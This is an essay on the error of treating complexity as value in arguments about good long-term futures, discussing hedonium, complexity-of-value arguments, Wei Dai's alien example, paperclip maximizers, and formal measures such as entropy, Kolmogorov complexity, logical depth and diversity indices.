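# Confusing complexity with value in arguments about good futures

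## Why simple futures are said to be bad, and where complexity enters

In debates about the long-term future, confusing complexity with value means treating a future as good because it is intricate, varied or rich. The confusion usually starts with an argument about a civilization with very advanced technology, which could devote nearly all its matter and energy to repeating one pleasant state across the galaxy. Critics think such a future would lose almost everything worth having, because what people value is complex. Many people find this argument persuasive, and it is then easy to think that complexity is what the repetitive future lacks.

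A simple optimized future is one in which nearly all resources go to repeating whichever state scores highest on some simple goal. The standard example is hedonium, the researcher Carl Shulman's name for computing hardware tuned to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. He called its painful counterpart "dolorium". Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), while writing about hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure minus pain. Life on Earth runs on a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and animal nervous systems on a smaller fraction still, so a civilization that ran conscious software on very efficient computers could produce so much pleasure that all biological life would be negligible in the total.

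Hedonium would be simple because simpler minds take fewer resources to run. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with hedonism as its final goal and listed ways it could save resources. It could simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, executive function and language. It could also model minds coarsely, replace frequent computations with a lookup table, and let many minds share most of their machinery. Each of these changes would yield more pleasure from the same resources, at least if the AI has the right definition of pleasure. Most of what anyone would recognize as a life would be left out, since the pleasure does not depend on it.

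According to the glossary of LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this debate, some people think a universe of hedonium would be good, while others think it would be bad and use this to argue that ultimate values do not all reduce to happiness. Most pluralists, who think that several things are good for people in their own right, accept that pleasure is one of them. As Theron Pummer (2017) notes, they disagree with hedonists about whether it is the only one. So a critic of hedonium can accept that the bliss would be real and good, and still object that other good things would be missing.

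### How much it takes to state what people value

The complexity-of-value thesis tries to explain why so much would go missing. In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that an AI that has to act well without further human guidance would need goals containing a large amount of data. He means this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. In his view, no short statement of what people care about can be accurate. He contrasts this with learning facts, where a few general principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and updating on evidence, were enough to take humans from locating fruit trees to general relativity. He denies that ethics has a core of that kind.

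His illustration comes from the philosopher William Frankena, who in 1973 drew up a list of things worth having for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) ranks it among the most comprehensive suggested. Its eighteen entries include life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, beauty and the experience of beauty, virtue, love and friendship, fairness in who gets what, achievement, freedom, self-expression, peace, novelty and a good name. Complexity is not on the list. The nearest entries are one for adventure and novelty and two for harmony and proportion, which Frankena ties to objects that somebody contemplates or to a person's own life.

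A hedonist may reply that people want freedom because it makes them happy, so the long list reduces to happiness alone. Yudkowsky answers that the outcome depends on how much power the optimizer has. An agent that cares only about happiness and can change the world only a little might well give people more freedom, since that makes them somewhat happier. With unlimited power, the same agent could produce more happiness by creating a great many brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. This is a good argument that maximizing happiness need not preserve freedom. It does not establish that freedom has any value when happiness doesn't depend on it, and a hedonist can simply deny that it does.

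Yudkowsky supports the thesis with three narrower claims. One, which he calls intrinsic complexity, is that values consist of many independent facts. He imagines somebody explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI offers a universe of tiny reward-learning programs, all receiving high rewards. After some correction, it offers a human brain with a wire in the pleasure center, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The explainer then has to add that friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. The AI could not have worked out the next answer from the previous ones at any stage.

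The incompressibility claim is that no simple principle summarizes these facts. Yudkowsky argues for it partly by counting. Only a minute fraction of 1,000-byte strings have a description even ten bytes shorter, so anyone who offers a one-line summary of human values is probably wrong. This argument is weaker than it looks, because human values are not a random string. Evolution produced them, and Yudkowsky allows that a fairly short program might pick them out by re-running evolution until it produced something like humanity. He sets such programs aside because they would need absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species along the way. He is therefore defending the claim that nobody has a short statement of human values that they could actually use.

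Fragility is the claim that near misses are worth little. A specification with 950 of its 1,000 bytes right may secure none of the value instead of 95 percent of it. An older entry on LessWrong compares this to dialing nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number, which doesn't reach somebody 90 percent similar to the friend. In that entry's example, leaving out the value of novelty results in a population replaying one optimal experience forever. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that understands everything about a life well lived except that somebody has to be conscious to live it. That AI could build an extremely complicated future with nobody conscious in it.

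None of this proves that hedonium is bad. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can settle the thesis for certain without first settling what ethics is about. The LessWrong entry also allows for a coherent alternative, that people may value many things while only a small, tractable subset of them matters morally. A hedonist can therefore accept Frankena's whole list as a description of what people value and still want hedonium. The thesis counts against hedonium only if the many things people value are also what makes a future good.

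### From complex values to complex futures

Suppose the critic has that premise. The case against hedonium is then that it keeps one good and loses the others, and there is no praise of complexity anywhere in it. The faulty inference goes further:

1. What people value is complex.
2. A simple optimized future fails to give people what they value.
3. So a complex future gives people what they value.

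Someone can accept both premises and still have no reason to believe the conclusion, because even if every simple future fails, nearly every complex future might fail too. The argument also shifts from calling people's values complex, meaning that an accurate statement of them would have to be long, to calling a state of the world complex.

A recipe for good bread has to specify the amounts of flour, water and salt, the oven temperature, and the order of the steps. Three words can't convey all that, but a long recipe doesn't necessarily make good bread. Two pages of random ingredients and instructions would almost certainly produce something inedible, and adding one of those pages to the good recipe would ruin it too. The good recipe is long because good bread requires specific ingredients and steps, so a baker who wants better bread should work on those details.

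The thesis, if true, even counts against the conclusion. Each independent requirement for a good future rules out some candidates. Suppose there are thirty independent yes-or-no requirements and an arbitrary future has an even chance of meeting each one. About one future in a billion then meets them all. These numbers are invented, but the more information it takes to specify a good future, the smaller the share of intricate futures that qualify. Fragility makes matters worse, because futures that narrowly miss the requirements have little value.

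In *complexity based moral values*, a post on LessWrong, the user Dmytry proposed that common-sense morality rests on an intuitive notion of complexity. Happiness that comes from rich stimuli and intricate neural circuitry seems worth pursuing, whereas happiness from a wire, a resistor and a battery seems bad because its banality revolts us. Dmytry meant this as a description of people's intuitions, not as a design for an AI. One commenter replied that people want each other to be happy for specific reasons "that just happen to not be simple". Enjoying a painting is one of those reasons, but an arithmetical fact about how many red and black cars someone passed on the way to work is not. Dmytry objected that appreciating a painting takes far more computation than counting cars. That is true, but an arbitrary condition can be as elaborate as you like and still be a silly reason to be happy.

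Another commenter compared complexity to consistency. If all of a person's beliefs are true, the beliefs are consistent, but someone who aims for consistency may change a true belief to fit a false one. The commenter concluded that complexity in human values is "a result, not a cause".

Two imagined futures show that a complex future need not be good. In the first, a version of which Bostrom has described, a civilization builds structures more intricate than anything on Earth, but nobody is there to experience any of it. In the second, the civilization is just as intricate, and its many inhabitants suffer in many different ways.

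### Kinds of value, and Moore's isolation test

A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests matter for its own sake, and the empty civilization has none. The suffering civilization has many, but their experience has negative valence, where valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it.

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from what it causes or signals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for them to get what they need, perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, eventually the only answer left is that something is just good, which means its value is intrinsic.

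Instrumental value is the value something has as a means. Things can also be good as signs. A medical test result, for example, may be good news about a patient's health without causing it. Complexity could easily be good in either way, but that would not make it good in itself. An intricate economy may serve the people in it, and an intricate culture may be a sign that its members are free and curious.

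The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore used an isolation test to judge whether a thing is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) traces the test to his *Principia Ethica* of 1903. It asks whether a universe containing only that thing would be good. In such a universe the thing has no good effects and is no sign of anything good, so any value that remains is its own. In 1912 Moore used a related comparison to argue against hedonism. He argued that a hedonist has to prefer a world of pleasure without knowledge, love, moral qualities or the enjoyment of beauty to a world that has all of these and slightly less pleasure, which he found absurd. This is very nearly the modern case against hedonium, made a hundred years before Shulman coined the word, and it does not appeal to complexity. But Moore's method produces judgments rather than proofs,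 so a hedonist who doesn't find the preference absurd can reject his conclusion.

The test also misses conditional value, which is value that a feature adds only when something else, such as welfare, is present. A feature that would be worthless alone may still have this kind of value. Moore allowed for it in his principle of organic unities, on which a whole can be worth more or less than we would get by adding up what each part is worth separately. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one part is worth *a* and another *b*, the whole may be worth *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is the value due to their combination.

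Moore used the principle against Henry Sidgwick, who had argued that pleasure must be the only ultimate good because a world without it would have no value. Moore answered that the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true. Pleasure might be necessary for anything to have value, while love or the awareness of beauty, though worth nothing alone, still makes a world with pleasure better. Complexity could work the same way, having no value alone but adding a good deal to a future in which people fare well. Someone who judges complexity worthless on its own has rejected the idea that it is good in itself, but could still think it improves lives that are already going well.

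This suggests an order for examining an argument that moves from complexity to value. The first step is to identify what is being called complex and by what measure, because the formal measures disagree and one of the best known gives its highest scores to random noise. The next is to test the claim on the civilization with nobody in it, and then on the one full of suffering. A claim that fails there may survive in a narrower form, so the third step is to ask whether any theory makes organized complexity good in itself and under what conditions variety adds value. After that it is fair to judge particular writings, above all the essays on "fun theory" in which Yudkowsky asks what would keep a very long life worth living, and to look for premises that would support the case against hedonium without the faulty inference.

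## Finding what the word complex describes in an argument

In an argument about the future, "complex" may describe what somebody values, the state of the world they end up with, or the process that produces it. One of these can be complex while another is simple, as with a pane of window glass. The pane is a very simple object, but making it takes a furnace, a bath of molten tin and a plant that runs day and night. The buyer may want it for daylight, the view, warmth and quiet. In this case "complex" describes the manufacturing process and perhaps the buyer's reasons, but not the glass itself.

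Complexity of outcome is how intricate, varied or hard to produce a state of the world is, whatever its worth. Because "hard to produce" invites people to mistake the factory for the glass, it helps to leave the process aside at first. Values and outcomes can each be simple or complex, which makes four combinations:

| | Simple outcome | Complex outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple values** | An AI that cares only about happiness fills the galaxy with identical blissful brains. | An AI that cares only about making as many kinds of beetle as possible fills the galaxy with different beetles. |
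| **Complex values** | An alien with every human value, plus one far stronger wish, fills the universe with bliss. | A hundred billion people with many different aims live in many different cultures. |

The AI that cares only about happiness is Yudkowsky's example. The many cultures come from "common-sense utopia", a scenario in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies how the future could go well. Everyone in that scenario is happy, free to do almost anything harmless, and able to choose among a wide range of groups to join. In both cases the outcome is about as complex as the values behind it, and someone who had seen only cases like these might think this is always true.

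### How complex values can lead to a simple universe

The alien comes from Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), a post on LessWrong. Dai accepted that people's values don't reduce to a few simple rules, and that people who miss this will underestimate how hard it is to build an AI with good goals. But he objected that people on LessWrong had started to assume that agents who inherit all of human values must create a future that is just as complex.

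His alien has all the values of a typical human and an extra one. The alien wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, another name for hedonium, and gives this orders of magnitude more weight than all his other goals. As long as he has no means of doing it, he is hard to tell apart from a normal human. But if he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe will turn out rather simple. His values are no simpler than ours, since they include all of ours plus the extra one.

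An alien with such a convenient wish shows only that the inference can fail, but Dai suspected that something similar might be true of people. Past some point, more resources seem to do little to satisfy most human values. A person can keep up with only so many friends, for instance, however many resources are available. If only a few values still benefit from more resources once people control a galaxy, those few will largely determine what the galaxy looks like.

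For example, suppose somebody has ten values. Nine are worth up to 100 points each, and each needs the resources of one star to reach its maximum. The tenth is worth one point per star, without limit. With only nine stars, this person would use them all for the first nine values. With the hundred billion or so stars of the Milky Way, they would still use nine stars for those values and the rest for the tenth. An AI that had only the tenth value would miss about 900 points out of a hundred billion, or roughly one part in a hundred million.

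Dai did not claim that human values are like this. He was uncertain which of them scale and what people would do with the universe if they could shape it as they wished. He also warned that a universe shaped by a few values need not be simple. One commenter listed some human wishes that might scale: safety from every danger in the universe, as many descendants as possible, power, immortality, being better than every other being, exploration, and compassion. Another suggested curiosity. Even if few values scale, the complexity of the outcome depends on which ones do. Someone who wanted to fill a galaxy with their own descendants would probably make it rather monotonous, while an explorer might keep looking for whatever is new.

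The question mattered to Dai because, if a few values account for nearly everything people want, programmers might write just those into a superintelligence by hand and avoid the difficult and dangerous work of getting a machine to extract or extrapolate everybody's preferences. Whether this is a good idea would depend on how the loss from leaving out the other values compares with the expected loss from errors in the extraction. He hesitated to publish the post because underestimating the complexity of human values is arguably the greater danger, and a reader could use his argument as an excuse for clinging to "One Great Moral Principle".

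### Adding values up and multiplying them

Dai's shortcut assumes that values are added together, as they are in the example with the ten values. He noted that if a value doesn't scale but multiplies one that does, the programmers would have to include it too.

To see why, suppose that each of the nine limited values, including freedom, runs from 0 to 1, and that the total is the number of stars multiplied by all nine. If the AI leaves freedom at zero, the total is zero no matter how many stars it uses. If it leaves freedom at one half, half of the galaxy's value is lost. Freedom now matters as much as everything else combined, though it made almost no difference to the total when the programmers summed the values.

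Forethought uses multiplication to explain how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise good future. In its toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but with five factors the expected product is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. If the factors include happiness, autonomy and diversity, a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity.

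Multiplying values together stops an optimizer from dropping the small ones, but it doesn't guarantee a complex outcome, because the optimizer can still repeat a single arrangement. Suppose the value of a community is its happiness times its freedom times the quality of its friendships. The best use of a galaxy might then be to find the small town that scores highest for the resources it takes and build it over and over. Forethought argues that whenever value grows in proportion to resources, there is some arrangement that would be best to repeat in this way, though it might be as large as a planet or as small as a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem. He argues that on almost every existing theory of how to rank populations, the best possible future consists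 of endless copies of whichever life produces the most value from the resources.

A galaxy of identical towns is monotonous, even if each town is intricate, with its shops and quarrels. Anyone who calls such a future complex should specify whether they mean each town or the whole galaxy. If the aim is a varied galaxy, variety across the galaxy has to be one of the values, even if many other values already multiply one another within each town.

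A commenter on Dai's post doubted that values are distinct enough to add or multiply. On this view, the values people call separate are vague perceptions of a single preference, and some of them govern how the others should fit together. This seems right for at least some values. For example, people want their friends to be honest with them, and they don't think of the honesty as a separate quantity they could trade for more friendship. If most values are like this, Dai's shortcut is risky, because programmers could not leave out the minor values without damaging the major ones. The alien is still a counterexample, since Dai stipulates that one wish outweighs all the others.

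### Simple goals and the machinery they need

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, thought that people more often make the opposite mistake of seeing a complex outcome and assuming that complex values must have produced it. He replied to Dai that simple goals can have complex results. Having as many offspring as possible leads to immense diversity, and winning at Go leads to very elaborate Go-playing programs. Even filling the universe with orgasmium would require interstellar travel, nuclear fusion, molecular nanotechnology and the conquest of any civilization that got in the way. Dai did not dispute the general point, and reminded Tyler that the post had already said that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes.

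Another of Tyler's examples was the r-pentomino, a pattern of five cells in the Game of Life, a grid on which a few fixed rules determine which cells are alive at each step. The pattern keeps changing for more than a thousand steps. Another commenter objected that the result only looks complex, since a short program reproduces all of it, and Tyler agreed that its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest such program, is low. By that measure, the complexity of the best outcome for a simple goal is also limited, so part of this dispute was about how to measure complexity.

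Tyler had made a similar argument in an earlier discussion, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, about the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He asked how anyone could call it dull if it mastered artificial intelligence, space travel, fusion and how to dismantle planets. The computer scientist Venkat Arun writes in *Let's make paperclips!* that "a barren objective does not necessarily produce a barren world." He expects a paperclip maximizer's world to have science and engineering on a vast scale. He thinks it might even have play and art, if creative thought needs them, and some machine equivalent of friendship.

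Some of the richness Arun describes would appear only if the machines stopped pursuing the objective. Without a central authority to enforce paperclip production, he argues, machines that devoted a little more to copying themselves and a little less to paperclips would gradually take over, until paperclip making was a vestigial habit. Much of that world's variety would come from competition among machines. Arun expects that machines under a central controller would be closer to a single organism, with a few rogue machines surviving inside it like viruses in a body.

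Tyler also used Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to argue that complex values may be less important than they look. Its function for evaluating positions had 8,000 parts, but an engineer who lost them all could develop an equivalent machine knowing only that it was supposed to win at chess. Tyler thought human values were implementation details of the same kind. A commenter answered that if Deep Blue had feelings, and found joy and meaning in those 8,000 parts whether or not it won, then losing them would be a horrible disaster from its point of view. This is a good answer in the case of people. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, but people who love music don't usually love it as a means of having descendants.

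The main reply to Tyler is that industrial machinery is not the kind of complexity people care about. One commenter imagined a magic button that turns the universe directly into orgasmium, with no starships or fusion plants along the way. Tyler dismissed this as "a wild and highly-improbable fantasy world", but the button doesn't need to be probable to separate the outcome from the process. A critic who thinks orgasmium would be a terrible waste is unlikely to think better of it because an AI had to build starships first. The commenter added that human morality mainly values the complexity of conscious minds and their societies, which differs from the complexity of technology made by unconscious optimizers. Tyler responded that he had been talking about where complexity comes from, not about human values in particular. He was right on that narrower question, and the reply doesn't contradict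 him.

The machinery might also stop being interesting soon. *The Last Paperclip*, a short story, tries to make the best case that any superintelligent AI is good enough if we ask only that it be interesting. One argument in the comments was that the universe may have no single best strategy, because some mathematical problems relevant to making paperclips may have no general solution. A reader answered that such problems may never come up in practice, and that games tend to be richest at middling levels of skill. Weak players have few coherent strategies and better players have many, but near perfection the choice narrows again to whatever works best. A paperclip maximizer might have a short inventive period, discover the best way to make paperclips, and then repeat it for trillions of years. The story's author conceded that the maximizer would be much less interesting if physics allowed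 it to turn all of space into paperclips directly. Otherwise, the author thought, it would have to stay intelligent as long as most of the space ahead of it held other intelligent beings. Neither could show which kind of universe we live in. Even if the maximizer never ran out of interesting problems, that alone would not make its work worth doing.

### What an argument has to add

To infer a complex future from complex values, one therefore has to show that the values that scale require intricacy or variety. Showing that people have many values is not enough, because Dai's alien has all of them. Inferring complex values from a complex future requires a different premise, that no simpler values would have produced that future. Tyler's examples make this premise hard to defend. An astronomer who discovered a galaxy full of elaborate industry could not conclude that its builders cared about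 friendship and beauty, since they might only want paperclips.

The word "values" can also mislead, because it can mean either what people care about or what is worth caring about. In the comments on Dai's post, the philosopher Toby Ord said that belief in complex values fits well with moral anti-realism, which denies that there are moral facts independent of what people think or want. If value depends on human nature, it can be as complex as human nature. Moral realism, which holds that there are such facts, fits better with simple values. Ord thought LessWrong users were much too confident in anti-realism, and cited a survey in which 56.3 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward realism and 27.7 percent anti-realism. Carl Shulman pointed out that the gap was much smaller among specialists in metaethics, at 42.5 percent to 38.2. These figures don't settle whether the moral facts,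 if there are any, are simple, since a realist can also believe, as Moore did, that several different things are good.

Values can be complex without being good. A torturer with very particular tastes has complex values, and his ideal world may be intricate too. A useful check is to rewrite an argument without the word "complex". Anyone defending the step from complex values to complex outcomes then has to explain why a long list of wishes could only come true in an intricate world.

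## Choosing a measure of complexity

Some arguments do need the word "complex", and anyone who makes one should say how they measure complexity. Computer scientists and ecologists use several measures, which rank the same things in different orders. Three strings of a million binary digits show how much the measures differ. The first is all zeros, the second records tosses of a fair coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and the third is the first million binary digits of π, which begin 11001001000011111101. The digits of π look like coin tosses, although the definition of π fixes every one.

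### Why random noise scores highest

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict what a random process will produce. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has two results with probability ½ each, so its entropy H is 1 bit per toss, or a million bits for a million tosses. A machine that always prints zeros has an entropy of 0. The ecologist Lou Jost explains in *Entropy and diversity* that H is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which result occurred, if you ask them as efficiently as possible.

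Strictly speaking, entropy is a property of the process that produces a string, not of the string itself, which makes π a difficult case. A machine that always prints π has an entropy of 0, because anyone who knows the machine can predict every digit. But someone who knows nothing about the machine and just counts the zeros and ones will find about as many of each, and will estimate nearly one bit per digit. So π scores the same as either the zeros or the coin tosses, depending on which calculation we choose.

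Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, avoids this problem because it applies to a single string x:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and U is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can simulate any other. The zeros have a very low K because a short loop prints them. So do the digits of π, because a short program can compute them from a formula.

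For nearly every string of coin tosses, however, the shortest program is little more than an instruction to print the string, followed by the string itself. This is because, as in Yudkowsky's counting argument, there are far fewer short programs than strings.

Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, so maximizing the Kolmogorov complexity of the future would mean filling it with noise. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that the usual kinds of entropy are also highest for random noise, whereas a measure of what people find interesting should be low for both simple and random things.

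### How much work it takes to produce something

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a better measure of organized complexity, meaning structure that took much computation to build. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) quotes one of his examples, a table of the positions of the Moon and planets on every day for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating, which is what Bennett wanted to measure.

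The obvious way is to time the shortest program. The trouble is that the shortest program may be a freak. Suppose that it has 1,000 bits and runs for a billion years, and that another program with 1,003 bits prints the same string in a second. It would be odd to say that the string takes a billion years to produce because of three bits. A slightly different computer might also make the quick program the shorter of the two. So the usual definition allows programs that are a little longer than necessary:

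depth of x = min{T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s}

T(p) is the number of steps p takes, and s is the number of extra bits allowed. Depth is the shortest running time among programs for x that are at most s bits longer than the shortest program for x.

Bennett's final definition requires p itself to be nearly incompressible, instead of comparing p with the shortest program for x. No description of p may be shorter than p by s bits or more. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he compares programs to scientific explanations. A program that someone could shorten by s bits is like a theory with s bits of ad hoc assumptions. A string is deep if every quick way of producing it relies on a program with many such assumptions. Vereshchagin and Shen note that this definition of depth is harder to satisfy than the usual one, because it also rules out strings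 that a long but incompressible program can print quickly.

The zeros are shallow because a loop prints them about as fast as any program can. The coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program only copies out a list. A program that contained the digits of π would be just as fast, but it would be nearly a million bits longer than necessary, so neither definition allows it for any reasonable s. The short programs have to calculate the digits, and with a simple formula the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, to something like a trillion steps instead of a million.

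| | A million zeros | A million coin tosses | A million digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entropy, from how often 0 and 1 occur** | 0 | about a million bits | about a million bits |
| **Kolmogorov complexity** | very low | about a million bits | low |
| **Logical depth** | low | low | higher |

Only logical depth singles out π, though by less than it first appears. A program a few thousand bits longer can use a much faster method of multiplying large numbers, so the work of computing π grows only a little faster than the number of digits. Some strings have far greater logical depth than π.

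Aaronson and colleagues discuss two other measures that are low for random strings, but neither singles out π. One, apparent complexity, is the entropy or Kolmogorov complexity of an object after blurring removes its fine detail. They developed it for a simulated cup of coffee with cream on top. The cup is easy to describe when the liquids are separate or fully mixed, but harder to describe while tendrils of cream are spreading through the coffee. In their simulation, the compressed size of the blurred picture rose and then fell, provided the particles got in one another's way. Blurring would turn both π and the coin tosses into a uniform gray, so apparent complexity is low for both.

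The other measure, sophistication, counts the part of a short description that states a pattern, but not the part that lists random details. More exactly, it is the smallest K(S) of any set S that contains x and satisfies K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + s, where |S| is the number of strings in S. Sophistication is low for both the coin tosses and π. For the coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of a million digits, which is very easy to describe. For π, S can contain only π's digits, which a short program can print.

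Aaronson and colleagues also object to logical depth, because short programs can quickly produce patterns that look very complicated. In the Game of Life, for example, a computer needs only an instant to run Tim Tyler's r-pentomino until it settles down. People who admire how intricate such a pattern looks are therefore not admiring its logical depth.

### Counting the kinds of things in a population

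Someone who wants a diverse future probably cares less about programs than about how many kinds of things it contains. Ecologists often measure this with entropy, using the share of the population that belongs to each species in place of probabilities. Jost argues that entropy itself is not diversity. A forest with sixteen equally common species seems twice as diverse as one with eight, but its entropy is 4 bits instead of 3. He recommends converting entropy into an effective number of kinds:

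D = exp(H)

This formula uses natural logarithms for H. If H is measured in bits instead, D is 2 to the power H, which gives 16 for the first forest and 8 for the second. D is the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy as the actual population. On this index, the string of zeros has one kind of digit, and the other two strings have about two each.

When some kinds are rare, D is lower than a simple count. Suppose that one of eight species makes up 93 percent of a forest and the other seven make up 1 percent each. Then D is about 1.5. Other indices give different answers. Exp H belongs to a family called the Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) defines as

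D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The number q sets how much weight common species get. At q = 0 the formula counts species, so the lopsided forest scores 8. As q approaches 1 the formula becomes exp H, which gives 1.5, and at q = 2 it gives about 1.2. Two people who agree about every tree in the forest can still disagree about whether it is diverse if they use different values of q.

Suppose that one civilization has eight equally common kinds of joy, and another has eight equally common kinds of pain, including toothache, nausea and grief. In both civilizations, each kind has a share of 1/8, so the entropy is −8 × 1/8 × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits and the effective number of kinds is 8.

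The result also depends on how we divide things into kinds. Jost notes that if you split every species into two equal groups, such as males and females, and count each group as a species, the diversity doubles. If all eight joys are as common in the morning as in the evening, someone who counts morning joys and evening joys separately will get sixteen kinds, even though nobody's life is any different.

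### Describing the best outcome for a simple goal

Kolmogorov complexity does allow a precise claim about agents with simple goals. Suppose that an agent can bring about any one of a finite set X of outcomes, and that a program u, the agent's utility function, gives each outcome a score. If several outcomes share the highest score, a fixed rule selects the one that comes first in the list. The following program then finds the best outcome, b:

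1. List all the outcomes in X in a fixed order.
2. Use u to score each one.
3. Print the first outcome with the highest score.

The program has to contain a description of X, a description of u, and the instructions for these three steps, which are equally long whatever the goal is. The shortest program for b can't be longer than this one, so

K(b) ≤ K(u) + K(X) + c

where c is a constant. If u takes 10,000 bits, X takes 5,000 and the instructions take 1,000, then some program of 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes, describes the best outcome completely, even if that outcome fills a galaxy.

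Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, uses a version of this bound to explain why the shapes that minimize energy are so often regular. In his simplest example, X contains every string of a given length and u counts the ones, so the best string is all ones. X can be simple even when most of its members are not. "All strings of a million digits" is a short description, but most of those strings have no short description of their own. The same bound holds for the worst outcome, since reversing u takes only a few more bits.

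The rule for ties can affect how complex the outcome is. Suppose the goal is for the first digit of a string to be 1. Half of all million-digit strings achieve this perfectly, and nearly all of those look random. If the program above lists the strings in numerical order, it would print a 1 followed by zeros, but an agent that didn't care about the other digits might produce any string that starts with 1. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer presumably doesn't care exactly how the atoms in its paperclips vibrate. A full record of the vibrations would have an enormous Kolmogorov complexity, even though the goal is simple.

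An agent may also fail to reach the best outcome, so Dingle's general formula adds the complexity of the rank of the outcome it does reach. Specifying which of the best million outcomes the agent reached takes only about twenty bits, but an arbitrary rank far down the list may take as many bits as the outcome itself. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a complicated utility function allows a complicated best outcome but doesn't require one. This is why Wei Dai's alien can have every human value and still fill the universe with identical bliss.

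### Short to describe and still very deep

The bound helps explain why people disagree about whether a simple goal can produce a complex universe. If they mean Kolmogorov complexity, a simple goal can't produce one when the set of outcomes is also simple and a fixed rule breaks ties. But the bound limits only the program's length, not its running time. If outcomes are a million binary digits long, the program would have to score 2 to the power 1,000,000 candidates.

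Sometimes there is a shortcut. We can tell that the string with the most ones is all ones without checking every string. For other goals, every shortcut may need a much longer program, in which case the best outcome is short to describe but still very deep. People who point to the starships and fusion plants that a simple goal might require may be thinking of something closer to depth.

Bennett illustrates how the two measures can differ by imagining the history of the Earth with every chance event replaced by the random-looking output of a deterministic program. The complex objects in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program would generate all of them. Their depth would be about the same as on the real Earth, since the program would still have to simulate billions of years of evolution.

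A galaxy of hedonium, made up of identical blissful brains, has a low Kolmogorov complexity if the goal and the set of possible outcomes are simple. Its effective number of kinds is 1. But it might be very deep. Bennett notes that copying an object hardly changes its depth, so the whole galaxy is about as deep as one of the brains. If finding the design that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy takes an immense search, and nothing about the result offers a shortcut, that one brain could be among the deepest objects ever made.

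A critic who calls hedonium simple is therefore probably referring to something other than depth. The objection may be to the repetition, which the diversity index measures, or to the lack of friendship, knowledge and freedom, which none of these measures capture.

### Limits of the measures

No general method can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, while others may print the string after a billion years, and there is no general way to tell which. In practice, people compress the string with a program such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file as an estimate. This gives only an upper limit on the complexity. Gzip finds no pattern in the digits of π, so by this method π looks as complex as the coin tosses.

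Logical depth has the same problem. According to Bennett, proving that a deep object is deep takes exponential effort, and proving that a shallow object is shallow is impossible, so researchers have to approximate depth. *Ecosystem complexity through the lens of logical depth* does this by timing the shortest known program that models an ecosystem. In tests on simulated planets called Daisyworlds, programs for the more realistic planets took longer to run, which fits most people's intuitions. But someone may later find a shorter program that runs faster or slower, and the result for a real forest would depend heavily on what the model leaves out.

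An object's measured complexity also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for π, the program for its digits is shorter than in a language without one. For any two languages, the lengths of an object's shortest programs differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. For this reason, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* treats an object's complexity as an objective property. That is reasonable when two objects differ greatly in complexity, as a million zeros and a million coin tosses do. If they differ by only a few hundred bits, a change of language can reverse which one counts as more complex.

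Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) goes further in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* and argues that there is no objective complexity at all. He considers a vocabulary with a single term for every possible fact about the world. In that vocabulary, every behavior can be described in one term, so all behaviors are equally simple. Nobody could use such a vocabulary, and in any realistic one some things will take longer to describe than others. Still, his argument shows that a ranking by complexity depends partly on the terms we start with.

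The measured complexity of a whole future also depends on which details we describe. All these measures apply to strings or lists of proportions, so someone has to decide how to represent a civilization as one. If they list the position and velocity of every atom, a cloud of warm gas may well have higher Kolmogorov complexity than a city with the same number of atoms, because the gas is more random. The city will score higher if they list only buildings and people.

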